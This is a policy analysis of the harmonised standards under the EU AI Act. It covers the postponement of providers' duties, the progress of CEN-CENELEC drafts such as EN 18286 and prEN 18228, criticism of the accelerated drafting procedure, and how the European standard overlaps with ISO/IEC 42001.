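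In principle, providers could have met their compulsory duties under the Act without any standard, because the standards were optional. The Commission could also have filled the gap with common specifications, but it had no plans to write any. Legislators instead amended the Act to postpone the duties because the standards were late. The standards bodies had no vote on the amendment, but their delay helped leave people who claim benefits or apply for jobs without the Act's protection for 16 more months.

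The legislators had a reasonable case for the postponement. If the duties had started on time, each provider would have had to interpret vague requirements alone, which would have been hardest for small companies, and inspectors in different countries would probably have judged similar systems differently. But the postponement applied to every high-risk duty, including those that a company could have met without a technical standard, such as registering its system in the EU database.

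### Where the other standards stand

By 21 October 2026 EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to the European Parliament. The Portail Qualité data sheet from July and the two catalogue and newsletter sources give the latest known stage of the main drafts:

| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | DIN issued a draft in English in June 2026 and in German and English in October |
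| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | With the Commission for preview in November 2025, in development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft due in December 2025, in development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft due in December 2025, in development in July 2026 |
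| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness are harder to match to a draft standard. In November 2025 a separate draft, the second part of prEN 18229, covered them, but by July the transparency draft had that number. The July list, which covers only major standards, includes no general draft on accuracy, though it does include work on testing systems that process images and language.

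CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but most look likely to miss that target. The risk management standard might meet it if the committee skips the formal vote. The new legal deadline leaves less time than it seems, because EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard must be adopted by about the start of September 2027 to be cited before the duties begin. To give companies a full year to apply a standard, CEN and CENELEC would have had to adopt it by September 2026, and only EN 18286 was adopted by then.

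The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers can follow a code of practice instead, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

### Was it slow?

EN 18286 arrived 15 months after its first deadline, but it was quick for a European standard. It took three years and five months to go from request to citation, compared with an average of six years. Drafting took under two years, compared with 3.1 years for harmonised standards written in Europe. Defenders of the standards bodies can fairly argue that the problem was the deadlines.

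Critics can accept all this and still object that legislators planned the law around standards that are almost never finished so quickly. The Commission knew how long standards usually take when it set its first deadline. Delays were easier to tolerate under other product laws because earlier rules or standards often covered the same products, but AI had far fewer of these.

EN 18286 was also probably one of the easier standards to write. There were decades of earlier quality management models to follow, such as ISO 9001, and the draft could leave the hardest questions, including how much risk is acceptable, to other standards. Its quick progress is therefore weak evidence that the standards on bias and datasets will follow quickly.

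### Speed against consensus

CEN-CENELEC defend the accelerated procedure as exceptional and temporary. They point out that working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they consulted organisations representing consumers, workers and small companies beforehand.

The concerned experts also have a good argument. A working group that receives a draft "for information and final comments" has less influence than one that writes the text. If JTC 21 also skips the formal vote, a valid objection from the enquiry won't be addressed until the next version, and the Commission may already have cited the current one. The shortcuts will also be used mainly where agreement is hardest to reach. The boards did not publicly name the six drafts, but the standards on bias and datasets are probably among them because they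 did not yet have a working draft in November 2025. Those are the standards most likely to conflict with equality and data protection law.

EN 18286 gives some support to both sides. It shows that the ordinary route can produce a unanimous draft in about a year, but only on a subject less divisive than discrimination. The European Ombudsman called for more transparency six weeks after the citation, too late for this standard but perhaps in time for the others.

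### Two standards for one company

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that European standards preferably build on international ones, and that Europe writes its own only where the international ones do not align with the Act. Some critics, such as Cory at ITIF, fear a split from ISO and see new European standards as barriers for foreign companies. Whether the European quality management standard breaches trade law depends largely on whether ISO/IEC 42001 counts as a relevant international standard.

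CEN and CENELEC could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with European changes, a route they rarely use. They would have had to replace its idea of risk, its aim and its free choice of controls. That would have left mostly vocabulary and audit routines, much of which JTC 21 borrowed anyway. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of audit, competence and corrective action from ISO's common text for management standards. It also has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001.

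This overlap limits the cost for the benefits company if it also sells outside Europe, where customers may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company can keep one set of training records, one document control system and one internal audit programme. The draft does not require a separate quality system, and it takes the provider's size into account.

The company will still need extra procedures for regulatory strategy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It will also have to assess some risks twice, because the suspended payments may be a low risk to the business but a high risk to claimants. Much of the cost falls on companies that sell in both markets, and smaller ones have fewer staff to share the work. A company that sells only in the EU can skip ISO/IEC 42001 unless a customer asks for it.
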